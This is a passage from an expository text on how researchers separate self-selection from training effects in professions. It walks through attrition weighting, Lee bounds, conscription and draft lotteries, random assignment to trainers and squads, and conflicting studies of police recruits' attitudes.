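Suppose that half of 100 trainees are strict about rules and half are relaxed. Training raises the relaxed trainees' conformity scores by 2 points and doesn't change the strict trainees' scores, so the true average change is 1 point.

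| | Start | Answer at the end | Chance of staying | Weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 45 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Relaxed | 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 2 | +2 |

The 70 people who answer at the end gained 0.71 points on average. After weighting, the 45 strict stayers count as 50 people and the 25 relaxed stayers count as 50, which gives the correct average gain of 1 point.

Weighting works if the relaxed leavers would have changed as much as the relaxed stayers did. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", which is a confusing name because the assumption allows leaving to depend on anything the researcher measured, though not on the change itself. If the 25 relaxed leavers were the ones whom the training didn't affect, the true average change is 0.5 points, and weighting moves the estimate from 0.71 to 1, further from the truth. The researcher couldn't detect this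 from the data.

Weighting also becomes less reliable when few people stay. The Swiss study of basic training shrank from 1,632 participants to 288. If the remaining participants were weighted back to the original group, each would represent between five and six people on average, and some would represent many more.

### Putting bounds on the effect

A researcher who doesn't want to assume anything about why people left can instead calculate the most that their leaving could have changed the result. Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed the best-known method for this while studying the Job Corps, a US programme that gives vocational training to disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. An experiment had randomly chosen which applicants could enrol. Lee wanted to know the programme's effect on wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who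 had a job. The employed people in the two groups were therefore not comparable.

The same thing happens when training affects who is still there to answer a questionnaire. Suppose the conformity scores of ten people in a comparison group change by −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, an average of 1. Ten similar people start police training. Two leave, and the other eight gain 1.5 points on average. The naive estimate of the training's effect is the difference between these averages, 0.5.

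If the groups were alike at the start, about two of the ten comparison people would also have left had they been trainees. Keeping those two makes the comparison unfair, but nobody knows which two they are. At the extremes, they are either the two with the lowest changes or the two with the highest.

| Comparison scores removed | Average of the rest | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 |
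| The two lowest (−2 and −1) | 1.625 | −0.125 |
| The two highest (3 and 4) | 0.375 | 1.125 |

The effect therefore lies between about −0.13 and 1.13. Because this range includes zero, dropout alone could have produced the apparent effect. The range accounts only for the missing people, and with so few trainees, chance error would widen it considerably.

In general, the researcher trims the group that kept more of its members. The share to trim is the difference between the two retention rates divided by the higher one, which here is (1 − 0.8) / 1, or 20 per cent. In the Job Corps study, Lee trimmed the programme group, because about 61 per cent of it had wages to report after four years, compared with 57 per cent of the control group. Lee removed about 6.8 per cent of the group's wages, first from the top and then, in a separate calculation, from the bottom, and found that the programme's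 effect on wages lay between a fall of about 2 per cent and a rise of about 9 per cent.

An older method fills in every missing score with the highest or lowest possible value. For the Job Corps, it gave a range from about −75 to +80 per cent, which is too wide to be useful. In the police example, on a scale from −1 to 7, each leaver could have changed by up to 8 points in either direction, and the estimated effect would range from −1.4 to 1.8.

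Lee's range is narrower partly because it applies only to people who would stay whether or not they were trained. It gives no information about the two trainees who left. People who would stay either way are the right group for studying how training changes those who become officers, but not for studying how the academy affects everyone who enters it.

The method also requires the two groups to be alike at the start, in how their members would change without training and in how likely they would be to leave if trained. Random assignment ensures this, apart from chance differences. When recruits chose the police and the comparison group didn't, the researcher has to argue that the groups were alike, and any error in that argument carries over to the bounds.

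The other requirement is that training affects retention in only one direction. It may make some people leave the study, or keep in some who would otherwise have left, but it can't do both. This holds automatically in the example because everyone in the comparison group answered, so there was nobody for training to keep in.

Trimming can fail when both groups lose people. Suppose that eight of ten people answer in each group. The retention rates are equal, so there is nothing to trim and the simple comparison looks sound. But the academy may have driven away two people who would have answered as civilians, while two others may have answered only because they were given the questionnaire in class instead of at home. The eight who answered in each group would then be a different mix of people. Lee suggests checking whether the people who remain in each group had similar characteristics at the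 start, which would catch the problem if those two kinds of people differ in something the researcher recorded.

When the requirement holds, equal retention rates suggest that attrition has caused little bias. Lee checked survey non-response in the Job Corps data separately from employment. At week 90, 82.2 per cent of the control group had complete records, and the programme group's rate was 0.3 percentage points lower. He concluded that non-response had probably caused little bias.

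Baseline information can narrow the range. Suppose that the first five comparison people, who changed by −2, −1, 0, 0 and 1, had all been strict about rules at the start, that the five who changed by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 had all been relaxed, and that one strict trainee and one relaxed trainee left. The researcher now removes one person from each group of five. Removing the lowest from each leaves an average of 1.375, and removing the highest leaves 0.625, so the effect lies between about 0.13 and 0.88, a range that no longer includes zero. Real questionnaires seldom predict change this neatly, but asking a few more questions on day one takes little effort.

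Lee's method needs a comparison group, which most studies of empathy in medical students lack. Researchers can still calculate how different the missing students would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose that the 26-point fall in response rates that Colliver and colleagues found was from 80 to 54 per cent, that about a third of the students who answered at first (26 out of 80) did not answer again, and that those who answered both times lost 4 points on the Jefferson scale.

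The true average change would be zero only if the missing third had gained about 8 points. That is more than the 7.2 points that Díez and colleagues measured in Navarra, where the course included workshops on empathy, so non-response is unlikely to explain the whole decline. But if the missing students had gained only about 2 points, the true decline would be half as large.

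## Using lotteries and random assignment

If a coin toss decided who joined a profession, recruits and civilians would be alike on average, even in the unrecorded motives that matching can't balance, because wanting the job wouldn't affect the toss. Without the training, the two groups would have changed in parallel, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. A researcher could therefore estimate the training's effect from a single survey years later, without a baseline.

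A police force is unlikely to choose its recruits at random, but several governments have used lotteries to decide who does military service, and some organizations assign recruits to trainers or teams more or less at random.

### When people can escape the draw

People don't always do what a lottery tells them to. Some of the men it picks fail the medical examination or find a way out, and some of the men it passes over volunteer. Comparing men who served with men who didn't would bring selection back in. Researchers instead compare everyone the lottery picked with everyone it passed over, whatever those men did next, and then scale up the difference:

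effect of serving = (average outcome of men picked − average outcome of men passed over) ÷ (share of men picked who served − share of men passed over who served)

Suppose 70 per cent of the men picked and 10 per cent of the men passed over serve, and years later the men picked score 0.06 standard deviations higher on conformity than the men passed over. The effect of serving is then 0.06 ÷ (0.70 − 0.10), or 0.10 standard deviations.

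The division works because only some men's service depends on the lottery. In this example, 10 per cent would serve whatever the draw (always-takers), 30 per cent would never serve (never-takers), and the other 60 per cent serve only if the lottery picks them (compliers). The draw makes no difference to the first two groups, so the compliers must account for the whole difference of 0.06. Here is one set of scores that would produce it.

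| | Share of men | Average score if picked | Average score if passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Compliers | 60% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Never-takers | 30% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.05 | −0.01 |

If the lottery picked half the men, those who served would average 0.20 and those who didn't would average −0.10. A researcher who compared the two groups directly would estimate the effect of service as 0.30, three times the true effect for compliers.

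The estimator depends on several assumptions. The draw must be random and affect the outcome only by changing who serves. There must be no defiers, men who would serve only if the lottery passed them over. The draw also must not affect who answers the survey, since the groups that respond may then no longer be comparable. It also has to change who serves by a reasonable amount, because dividing by a small change in service magnifies errors along with the effect. If the lottery raises service by only 17 percentage points, the division multiplies both by about six.

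Even when all this holds, the result applies only to compliers. The always-takers score 0.50 in both columns, so the lottery can't show what service did to them. They are the volunteers, the men most like people who choose a profession. A reluctant conscript may change more than a volunteer because he starts further from the army's values, or less because he resents being there.

### Conscription in Argentina

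Argentina conscripted men by lottery for most of the twentieth century. Each year, officials at a public session assigned a number from 1 to 1,000 to every combination of the last three digits of the national identity number. The government later announced a cut-off, and men with numbers above it had to serve if they passed their examinations. Service lasted at least a year, and up to two in the navy.

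Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs*, used this lottery to study how service had affected men decades later. In 2018 they emailed a survey to about 19,000 men born between 1958 and 1976, and 1,133 completed it. A lottery number above the cut-off raised the chance of having served by 39 percentage points. The researchers combined five traits into one index and five attitudes into another, and found that service moved men towards a "military mindset" by 0.34 standard deviations on traits (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.14 to 0.54) and 0.38 on attitudes (about 0.16 to 0.60).

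The separate results are less uniform. In the table below, traits are scored out of 100 and attitudes are percentages of men who agree. Each average is the effect divided by the percentage change that Ertola Navajas and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Average for men not called | Effect of service | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 74 | −5.4 | Yes |
| Discipline | 75 | +0.6 | No |
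| Conservatism | 64 | +3.5 | Yes |
| Authoritarianism | 52 | +2.8 | No |
| Belligerence | 46 | +4.4 | Yes |
| Supports right to bear arms | 16 | +14.6 | Yes |
| Justifies violence to solve conflicts | 19 | +8.8 | No |
| Accepts intervention in other countries | 24 | +8.9 | No |
| Supports conscription | 43 | +17.0 | Yes |
| Accepts coups | 6.5 | +18.3 | Yes |

Ertola Navajas and colleagues write that conscripts became more disciplined and more authoritarian, but the evidence is weakest for these two traits. The estimate for discipline is almost zero, and the one for authoritarianism is compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 8. A year in an institution built on obedience may therefore have made men slightly more authoritarian, but the evidence does not clearly show that it did.

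They also conclude that service affected attitudes more than traits, which fits the idea that attitudes are easier to change. But in standard deviations, the attitude and trait indexes moved by nearly the same amount. The rise in support for coups, from 6.5 per cent to about 25 per cent, looks dramatic partly because so few men accept coups to begin with.

Only 6 per cent of the men invited by email answered, and men with little education were under-represented. This pattern of response would bias the comparison if it differed between men above and below the cut-off. The invitation didn't mention conscription, and 48.7 per cent of the men who answered had numbers above the cut-off, compared with 47.7 per cent in the population. So the draw seems to have had little effect on how many men answered, though it could still have affected which ones did.

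The lottery estimates were also larger than those from comparing men who had served with men who hadn't. If selection had exaggerated the simple comparison, the lottery estimates should have been smaller. Ertola Navajas and colleagues suggest that compliers are easier to influence than volunteers or men who find a way out of serving. If so, the lottery estimates overstate the effect of service on people who choose it. The researchers themselves say their results may not hold for volunteers.

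In *Nation-Building Through Military Service*, Ronconi and Ramos-Toro (2023) used the same lottery and surveyed 3,086 men born between 1944 and 1975. About 12 per cent of the men not called had served, and being called raised this by 39 percentage points. Service increased national pride and attachment to Argentina by 0.23 standard deviations. It had almost no effect on an index of civic attitudes, which covered voting, tax evasion and taking the law into one's own hands. It also did not significantly change the outcomes closest to the values benevolence and universalism, which were altruism, trust in other people and moral universalism (roughly how far someone's concern extends beyond their own circle).

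Ronconi and Ramos-Toro also found that former conscripts were less likely to object to neighbours who were indigenous or of another sexual orientation. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in tolerance in the other survey. The tolerance scale may measure patience with people in general, while the question about neighbours concerns particular groups of Argentinians, whom conscripts had often lived alongside. The difference could also be due to chance, since both surveys covered many outcomes and results from two samples drawn from one lottery can easily differ on a few of them.

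When researchers split these samples, the estimates become much less reliable. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro argue that conscripts took on the views of the government they served under. They estimate that service under Raúl Alfonsín, whose government intervened in the economy, raised the share of men who want economic regulation by 21 percentage points, and that service under the pro-market Carlos Menem lowered it by 84 points. The direction of the effect may be real, but only about 52 per cent of men who were not called up want regulation, so a fall of 84 points can hardly be right.

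Ronconi and Ramos-Toro report that men who served only because of the lottery were less likely than the rest of the sample to have a parent who had finished high school or college. Men from better-off families probably had more ways of avoiding service, so the Argentine results apply least to them.

### How a draft number can change attitudes without service

In December 1969 the United States drew birth dates at random to set the order in which young men would be drafted into the army, and in many cases sent to Vietnam. Erikson and Stoker (2011), in *Caught in the Draft*, used a study that interviewed high school seniors in 1965 and re-interviewed them in 1973, 1982 and 1997. They compared men with low draft numbers, whom the army would call first, with men whose numbers kept them safe from the draft. The men with low numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal, more likely to vote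 Democratic and more likely to abandon the party they had supported as teenagers.

Erikson and Stoker found that military service did not explain these differences. A low draft number gave a man a personal reason to care how the war went and who was running it, whether or not he ever served. *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes* (Green and Hyman-Metzger, 2024) lists earlier lottery studies and reports that the effects appeared only among students who had been heading for college.

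Draft numbers also changed men's behavior outside the army. Kuziemko (2010), in *Did the Vietnam Draft Increase Human Capital Dispersion?*, found that a low number, which meant a higher risk of being drafted, made white men more likely to attend college the following year. Among black and low-income men it reduced college attendance and increased delinquency, which Kuziemko explains as an attempt to appear unfit for service. College and crime can both affect a man's attitudes, so a lottery-based estimate of the army's effect would wrongly include theirs.

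The error can be very large. Most of Erikson and Stoker's men were born around 1947, and by 1969 many men of that age had already enlisted or obtained deferments. Green and Hyman-Metzger found that among white men born between 1944 and 1949, the lottery raised military service by only 2.4 percentage points. Suppose that low draft numbers made such men 0.2 standard deviations more liberal. Attributing that whole shift to service would mean dividing 0.2 by 0.024, which gives an implausible effect of more than 8 standard deviations. The right conclusion would be that the low numbers themselves changed the men's views and service had little to do with it.

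Green and Hyman-Metzger used these differences between birth years as a test. They compared three groups of white men who answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, between 1978 and 2021.

| Year of birth | Men surveyed | Effect of the draw on service (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1944–49 | 2,112 | 2.4 |
| 1950–52 | 1,204 | 17.1 |
| 1953 | 399 | 3.2 |

Men born in 1953 received numbers, but the army never called any of them. If a bad number by itself changed racial attitudes, the change should appear in all three groups. It appeared only among men born between 1950 and 1952. In that group, men whose numbers were called were 0.07 standard deviations more favourable to Black people and to policies meant to help them. Multiplying by six gives an effect of about 0.43 standard deviations for men who served only because of the draw. Green and Hyman-Metzger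 attribute this effect to living and working with Black soldiers.

They acknowledge that this result is fragile. Their plan included 28 comparisons, and the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for that many tests. They also ran the same analysis on women, who were not in the lottery, and got an average effect of 0.04, more than half the size of the one for men. The women's result was not statistically significant, but it shows how easily chance can produce a difference of this size.

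The effect, if it was real, also faded. Their model estimates the difference between men with called and uncalled numbers at 0.18 standard deviations in 1978, shrinking by about 0.0055 a year, which would bring it to zero around 2010. The draft number's effects on political attitudes followed a similar course. Erikson and Stoker found only traces of them in the 1990s, and surveys in 2014 and 2016, which Green and Hyman-Metzger also describe, found no lasting effects on party or political attitudes.

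*An Empirical Justification for the Use of Draft Lottery Numbers* (2017) points out that officials did not shuffle the birth dates properly for the 1969 draw, so men born late in the year had worse odds than they should have had. Green and Hyman-Metzger report that this flaw seems to make no material difference to studies of public opinion.

A similar check is possible in Argentina, where men born in 1976 went through the lottery in May 1994 but never served, because the country abolished conscription that December. Ertola Navajas and colleagues compared the men with high and low numbers, as if the previous year's cut-off had applied, and found no differences. The men with high numbers had therefore spent months expecting to serve without measurably taking on military attitudes. This is mild evidence against anticipatory socialization among conscripts, but it comes from one birth year, and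 the other years in the survey each had between 37 and 81 men. Expecting a year of compulsory service is also different from hoping to join a profession.

### Lotteries among people who applied

Most professions take only people who want to join, so a lottery among applicants would be more useful than a draft. The Netherlands for many years gave out medical school places by lottery, with better odds for applicants with better school grades. A researcher who wants to know whether medical training makes people less empathetic could give an empathy questionnaire to winners and losers six years after the draw. The losers would have aged by the same six years and wanted to be doctors just as much, so this comparison would avoid the two biggest problems with studies that follow only medical students.

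Weighting a lottery by grades gives winners better grades than losers on average. Researchers can easily correct for this by comparing winners with losers only within the same grade band, where everyone had the same odds.

Losers who try again are a bigger complication. Suppose that 95 per cent of winners study medicine, that 45 per cent of losers get in on a later attempt, and that winners later score an average of 2 points lower than losers on the Jefferson empathy scale. Studying medicine then lowers the score by 2 ÷ (0.95 − 0.45), or 4 points, for applicants who would get in only by winning the first draw. The estimate leaves out always-takers, the applicants who would keep trying until they got in. If they are also the most idealistic, their loss of empathy would worry us most.

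Such a study would need about 560 winners and 560 losers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 2-point difference, if scores varied as much as they did among Li and colleagues' students in Shanghai.

The result would also depend on what the losers did instead. If most of them trained as nurses or physiotherapists, who also deal with patients, the comparison would show how medicine differs from other caring professions, and a fall in empathy common to all of them would not show up. Losing might also affect applicants directly. A rejected applicant may come to resent doctors, or decide that she never cared much about patients, which would make medicine look better for empathy than it is.

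### Random trainers and random squads

Some organizations assign people at random after they have joined. A police recruit who finishes the academy usually goes on patrol under a field training officer, an experienced officer who supervises and assesses them. Adger, Ross and Sloan (2023), in *The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force*, studied the Dallas police, where recruits are matched with trainers in a way that is as good as random. They looked at how often each trainer had used force in the past and how often the recruit did so afterwards.

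Recruits learned from their trainers' example. According to Northeastern University, where Ross works, trainers who are even slightly more inclined to use force, such as by handcuffing suspects more often, can raise a recruit's use of force by 14 to 18 per cent. Without random pairing, selection could have explained this increase, because a department might send its toughest recruits to its toughest trainers. The National Policing Institute describes a similar pattern in Indianapolis, where trainees took longer to first use force if their trainers had used it less. That result is harder to interpret unless trainees there were also paired with trainers at random.

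The Dallas study is good evidence that people in a police force can change how recruits behave, but it is not evidence about values, since a recruit can copy a trainer's way of making an arrest without caring more about power or obedience. Attitudes can also change while behaviour stays the same. In the *Randomized controlled trial of social interaction police training*, officers who took a course gave higher priority to communicating fairly with the public in an imagined encounter, but the researchers found no evidence in official reports that they used force any differently.

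The Dallas study also cannot measure the effect of joining the police, because every recruit in it joined. Suppose that field training with a gentle trainer raises a recruit's conformity by 3 points and training with a forceful one raises it by 4. The difference between the two groups is 1 point, the same as if gentle trainers had no effect and forceful ones added 1. The comparison cancels out any effect that all trainers share, which is most of what people mean when they say the job changes people. It does establish that at least one kind of trainer changes recruits, because if neither did, the two groups would end up alike.

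The Norwegian army let Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth randomize which squads included women during eight weeks of boot camp (*Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?*, 2021). Men in the mixed squads lived and worked with women. By the end, they were 14 percentage points more likely than men in all-male squads to think that mixed teams perform at least as well as single-sex ones, and 8 points more likely to think that couples should divide housework equally.

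Six months later, the men from mixed squads had the same attitudes as the others. Dahl and colleagues also found no long-term effect on whether men chose subjects, jobs or workplaces with more women. They conclude that such effects are unlikely to last without continuing close contact. A survey taken only on the last day of boot camp would have detected a real change but greatly overstated its importance.

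The Argentine effects, by contrast, persisted more than twenty years after the last conscripts went home. This may be partly because the conscripts served for a year or more rather than eight weeks. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro suggest another reason, that former conscripts reinforce the lessons by talking about them. About half the men not called said they at least occasionally discussed the values the army teaches, and service raised this share by 17 percentage points. Men who gave up a year of their lives may also want to believe it was worthwhile, which would help explain why so many of them favour conscription.

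The army also decided where in Argentina each conscript served, and Ronconi and Ramos-Toro used this to compare the effects of different postings. Service raised national pride and attachment by about 0.58 standard deviations among men posted to another province and by 0.20 among men who stayed in their own. As in Norway, the people someone serves with seem to matter. Detecting the change in men who stayed required comparing them with men the lottery had not selected.

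Each of these designs addresses a different question about a different group. The table includes matching for comparison because it is the only design aimed at everyone who chooses to join.

| Design | What it can identify | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Conscription lottery | Effect of serving, if the draw matters only through service | Men who serve only because the lottery picks them |
| Draft number that hardly changes who serves | Effect of being at risk of service | All the men in the draw |
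| Admission lottery | Effect of entering the profession instead of doing the next-best thing | Applicants who get in only by winning |
| Random assignment to trainers | Effect of one kind of trainer compared with another | Recruits who have already joined |
| Random assignment to squads | Effect of one kind of colleague compared with another | Recruits who have already joined |
| Matching, without a lottery | Effect of joining, if no unmeasured motive affects how people change | People who choose to join and have close matches outside |

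## Judging studies that disagree: police recruits

Police forces don't admit recruits by lottery, so most research on whether police work changes people relies on weaker designs, and the results conflict. Some researchers find that training makes recruits more tolerant, some find the opposite, and others find no change. *Police education and democratic policing in Taiwan* (Lin, Sidebottom and Wortley, 2023) lists only 13 studies from nearly 40 years that followed recruits over time, and none of them had a comparison group outside the police.

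### What the questionnaires measure

Many of these studies use one of two scales. The Right-Wing Authoritarianism scale measures submission to authority, aggression and attachment to convention. The Social Dominance Orientation scale measures how strongly someone prefers a society in which some groups rank above others. It includes the statement "This country would be better off if inferior groups stayed in their place."

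Authoritarianism and social dominance orientation scores need not change together, because a recruit can believe strongly in obeying orders without thinking that some groups are inferior. Both measures are broader than an attitude because they predict opinions on many subjects, but neither has people rank their goals, as a values questionnaire does. Authoritarianism is closest to the values of conformity and security, and social dominance orientation is closest to the value of power.

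Social dominance orientation seems to matter for police work. Hassan (2023) surveyed officers in one American state force for *Support for Democratic Policing among Frontline Police Officers* and found that those who scored high on it were more willing to use force and less willing to report a colleague's misconduct.

### The conflicting results

A 1982 British study tested 48 police recruits at the start and end of basic training, 36 probationer constables with an average of 20 months' experience, and 30 civilians of similar social and economic status. Recruits and probationers were both more conservative and authoritarian than the civilians. The recruits' scores fell during training, but the probationers gave the most intolerant answers to open questions about the death penalty and Black immigration. The researchers concluded that the police attract conservative people, that training temporarily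 liberalizes them, and that service then hardens their views on immigration.

*Prejudice in the police* (Gatto, Dambrun and colleagues, 2010) found that new French recruits were more prejudiced than the general working population, and that officers with a year of training were more prejudiced still. Authoritarianism accounted for the gap at entry. The gap after a year of training was associated with how far officers had accepted prejudice as normal in the force.

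Kemme, Hanslmaier and Abdul-Rahman (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in Germany in *Effects of selection and socialization within the police force on officers' attitudes*. They compared 274 police students with 892 members of the public and found hardly any sign of selection on punitiveness or authoritarianism. Students further into their course were less punitive and less authoritarian.

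Other researchers followed recruits without an outside comparison group. Oberfield (2012), in *Socialization and Self-Selection*, used surveys and interviews to track officers' views about using force over their first two years, and concluded that these views came from a mixture of selection and socialization. Schuck and Rabe-Hemp (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Academy Socialization on Police Integrity*, asked 655 American recruits how serious they thought various kinds of misconduct were. By the end of the academy, the recruits rated misconduct as less serious, including covering up for colleagues and breaking rules for a good cause.

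Garner (2005), in *Police Attitudes*, surveyed 41 American cadets halfway through an 18-week academy and again a year after they graduated. Agreement that an officer may occasionally bend the rules rose from 3.44 to 5.56 on a seven-point scale. Their confidence that they could influence crime fell from 6.44 to 4.98.

*A Study in the Nature of Police Values* (1995), a doctoral dissertation, is unusual because it measured work values. It followed 67 recruits from entry to two and a half years after the academy. On entry they cared more about altruism, risk and economic security than the average adult, and less about authority and autonomy. Altruism fell during training and was still lower at the end of the study. Many values that rose in the academy fell again in the field.

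The Taiwanese study by Lin and colleagues separates selection from socialization most clearly, at least in its design. It followed 585 police students in three cohorts and 43 criminology students at another university. The largest police cohort, about 285 people, had mostly come straight from school to a four-year course at the Central Police University. They first answered the questions before any teaching. The prejudice score combined the two scales described above, and a higher score means less prejudice.

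On entry, the police recruits and the criminology students did not differ significantly. Over the next two years the recruits' prejudice score went from 4.67 to 4.35, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations towards prejudice, and their support for human rights fell by about half a standard deviation. An older cohort hardly changed during its first year of police service.

A German panel from May 2026 had the best comparison groups. The researchers surveyed new police students three times in their first year, from entry to their first field experience, and compared them with a large population sample and with first-year university students who answered the same questions at the same times. The police students began with more trust in other people, more honesty and humility, and a higher social dominance orientation than average. Their social dominance orientation then rose further, while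 the other measures fell towards the population average.

| Study | First measurement | Comparison group | Follow-up | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British study, 1982 | Start of basic training | 30 matched civilians | To the end of basic training; probationers tested separately | Conservatism, authoritarianism | High at entry, lower after training; probationers less tolerant |
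| Gatto and colleagues, France | Single survey | Working population | None | Prejudice | High at entry, higher among officers with a year's training |
| Kemme and colleagues, Germany | Single survey | 892 members of the public | None | Punitiveness, authoritarianism | Hardly any gap at entry; lower among students further into the course |
| Oberfield | Early in the job | None | Two years | Views on using force | Both selection and socialization |
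| Schuck and Rabe-Hemp, United States | Start of academy | None reported | To the end of the academy | How serious misconduct is | Less serious by the end |
| Garner, United States | Middle of academy | None | One year after graduation | Rule-bending, influence on crime | More tolerant of rule-bending, less confident |
| *A Study in the Nature of Police Values*, United States | Before training | Published adult averages | Two and a half years on the job | 21 work values | Altruism fell; many other gains faded |
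| Lin and colleagues, Taiwan | Before teaching began | 43 criminology students | Two years | Human rights, moral reasoning, prejudice | No clear gap at entry; more prejudice later |
| German panel, 2026 | Entry | Public and university students | One year | Social dominance, trust, honesty | Social dominance rose; trust and honesty fell |

Lin and colleagues subtracted the criminology students' changes from the recruits' and reported significant effects on prejudice, human rights and moral reasoning, but the last two are weaker than they look. The published p-value for human rights is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Recalculating from the test statistics gives about 0.15 for human rights and 0.06 for moral reasoning, so the published figures appear to come from one-sided tests, which count a difference in only one direction. The p-value for prejudice is well below 0.05 with either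 kind of test.

The moral reasoning result is also weak evidence about the police. The recruits' scores barely changed, from 44.3 to 43.7 on a scale that ends at 75, so nearly all of the estimated 6.7-point effect must come from a rise in the students' scores. The students had started almost five points behind the recruits, and some of their rise may have been recovery from an unusually low first result. The estimates also assume that men and women would have changed in parallel, because 79 per cent of the students were women, compared with 22 per cent of the new recruits.

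### Do attitudes move more readily than values?

Attitudes towards particular things should be easier to change than values, and the sizes of the shifts broadly fit this. Garner's cadets moved 2.1 points on a seven-point scale for a statement about one practice at work. The Taiwanese recruits moved about 0.3 points on general seven-point scales, and the values of Bardi and colleagues' police trainees hardly changed.

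The comparison makes the idea look stronger than it is, though, because the meaning of Garner's statement changed. "As a police officer, I may occasionally 'bend' the rules" is a prediction when a cadet answers it and closer to a report when an officer does. Some of the increase may have come from cadets learning how they would act on the job.

The 1995 dissertation is evidence against the idea, since altruism is a value and it fell. But with 21 values and 67 recruits, a few changes could be chance. The recruits also began with unusually high altruism, perhaps partly because people about to join the police like to think of themselves as helpful. In the German panel, honesty and humility, which are traits, fell within a year. The difference between attitudes and values may help explain how far people moved, but it can't explain why people became more tolerant in some studies and less tolerant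 in others.

Garner also found that people are poor judges of how much they have changed. Only two of the 41 officers thought their attitudes had changed substantially. Most of the others doubted that their earlier answers were accurate, and the researchers had to show them the original forms. Asking serving officers whether the job has changed them is therefore nearly useless. The result also casts doubt on the remedy for response shift, which is to ask people to re-rate their former selves, because their ratings depend on the same memory.

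Increasing frankness could explain more of the evidence than regression to the mean. If police students stop trying to make a good impression as they settle in, their trust and honesty scores will fall and their social dominance scores will rise, as they did in the German panel. Regression to the mean could explain the falls in trust and honesty, but it would also have brought social dominance down towards the average. The university students had no police instructors to impress, so we can't measure the effect of frankness by comparing the police students with them.

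### The academy and the street

Another possibility is that recruits learn tolerance at the academy and lose it on the job. The 1982 study suggests this. Lin and colleagues describe two more studies, by Brown and Willis (1985) and Wortley (1992), in which authoritarianism fell during academy training and rose with field experience.

Their summary of earlier research lets us check how common that pattern is. It lists 12 results, each with a conclusion about an earlier stage, usually the academy, and a later one, usually work in the field.

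| | Improved | Hardly changed | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Later stage | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Only three of the 12 improved first and worsened later, so the academy does not reliably make people more tolerant. No result in the second row improved, which is a more striking pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the outcomes range from xenophobia to moral reasoning, and Lin and colleagues decided which direction counted as an improvement. Without comparison groups, maturation could also explain part of the declines. But the studies took place in different countries and decades, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce eight declines and no improvements.

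The length of follow-up matters here too. Charman (2017) found that cynicism and suspicion grew in British recruits between their first and fourth years, not before. According to Crimbrary's *From Crime Fighting to Public Protection* (2018), the interviews took place after five weeks, six months, one year and four years. If the study had ended after one year, it would have found little change. Lin and colleagues followed their older cohort only through the first year of service, so their finding of no effect in that year does not show that service has none.

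Academies also differ from one another. The Taiwanese recruits went through drill, group punishments and surprise room inspections, along with lessons in patriotism. Lin and colleagues suggest that these conditions taught obedience more effectively than the lectures taught human rights. Schuck and Rabe-Hemp found that recruits' views of misconduct worsened less with ethics training and more with unfair treatment by the organization. If so, an estimate of the academy's effect is an average over institutions that may change recruits in different directions.

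The effects of a good course may not last, either. *Effects of police ethics training on ethnic prejudice and social dominance orientation* (2023) tested a one-day programme about the Holocaust and human rights on 223 members of the Belgian police. Both prejudice and social dominance orientation fell. A month later, prejudice was still lower, but the researchers found no lasting effect on social dominance orientation. The drop in conservatism that the 1982 study found at the end of basic training may also have been temporary.

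*Warriors and Guardians* (2026), in *Police Quarterly*, adds another outcome to this list by examining how academy training affects recruits' ideas of what the police are for. Some officers see their role mainly as controlling crime, while others include keeping order and providing services. A recruit can move from the broader view to the narrower one without caring more about power, so this change would not show a change in values. Dropout could also shift the balance of views within a group of recruits. In interviews with 26 recruits at two academies in the American Midwest, some of those who saw themselves as guardians felt at odds with how the academy presented policing, and the researcher suggested that academies may be weeding such people out.

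### Whether countries recruit differently

Entrants differed from the public in the French study and the 1982 British one, but not clearly in the Taiwanese one. Taiwan's police may recruit a different kind of person. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which new recruits there mostly said they joined for job security and because of their parents' influence, motives that would draw people of every outlook.

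But the choice of comparison group explains the Taiwanese result just as well. Gatto and colleagues compared recruits with working people in general. Lin and colleagues compared them with students preparing for careers in criminal justice, who may share whatever draws people to the police. Lin and colleagues rejected this objection, arguing that two groups with the same outlook would not have diverged later. But two groups can start out equally authoritarian, both more so than the public, and then diverge because only one enters a police university.

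The test was also weak. With 283 recruits and 42 students, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 0.46 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. At entry, the recruits scored 0.14 points lower than the students on human rights, more than half the size of their later fall of 0.26 points. Lin and colleagues found no evidence of selection, but they could easily have missed a moderate amount.

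Germany is a better test of whether the country matters, since several researchers have studied selection there. Kemme and colleagues found hardly any gap in authoritarianism, but the 2026 panel found that entrants had a higher social dominance orientation. Friebel and colleagues (2019) found that applicants to the German police were more trustworthy than people who did not apply, which fits the panel's finding on honesty. *Conservative political orientation in the German police* (Bitterer and Kühne, 2026) used a household survey covering 1984 to 2020 and found that police officers were more conservative than people in other jobs, with selection contributing to the gap in party support. One country's recruits can therefore be more conservative, more trustworthy and more accepting of hierarchy than the public without being more authoritarian. Describing them by a single "police personality"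 would hide these differences, and much of the apparent disagreement between countries may come from studies measuring different outcomes.

Dharmapala and colleagues (2016) set out an economic model in which punitive people seek out law enforcement because the work lets them punish wrongdoers. The model's prediction is reasonable, but it is not an observation of who joins. Researchers often cite the paper as further evidence of selection, but it shouldn't count as another study in favour.

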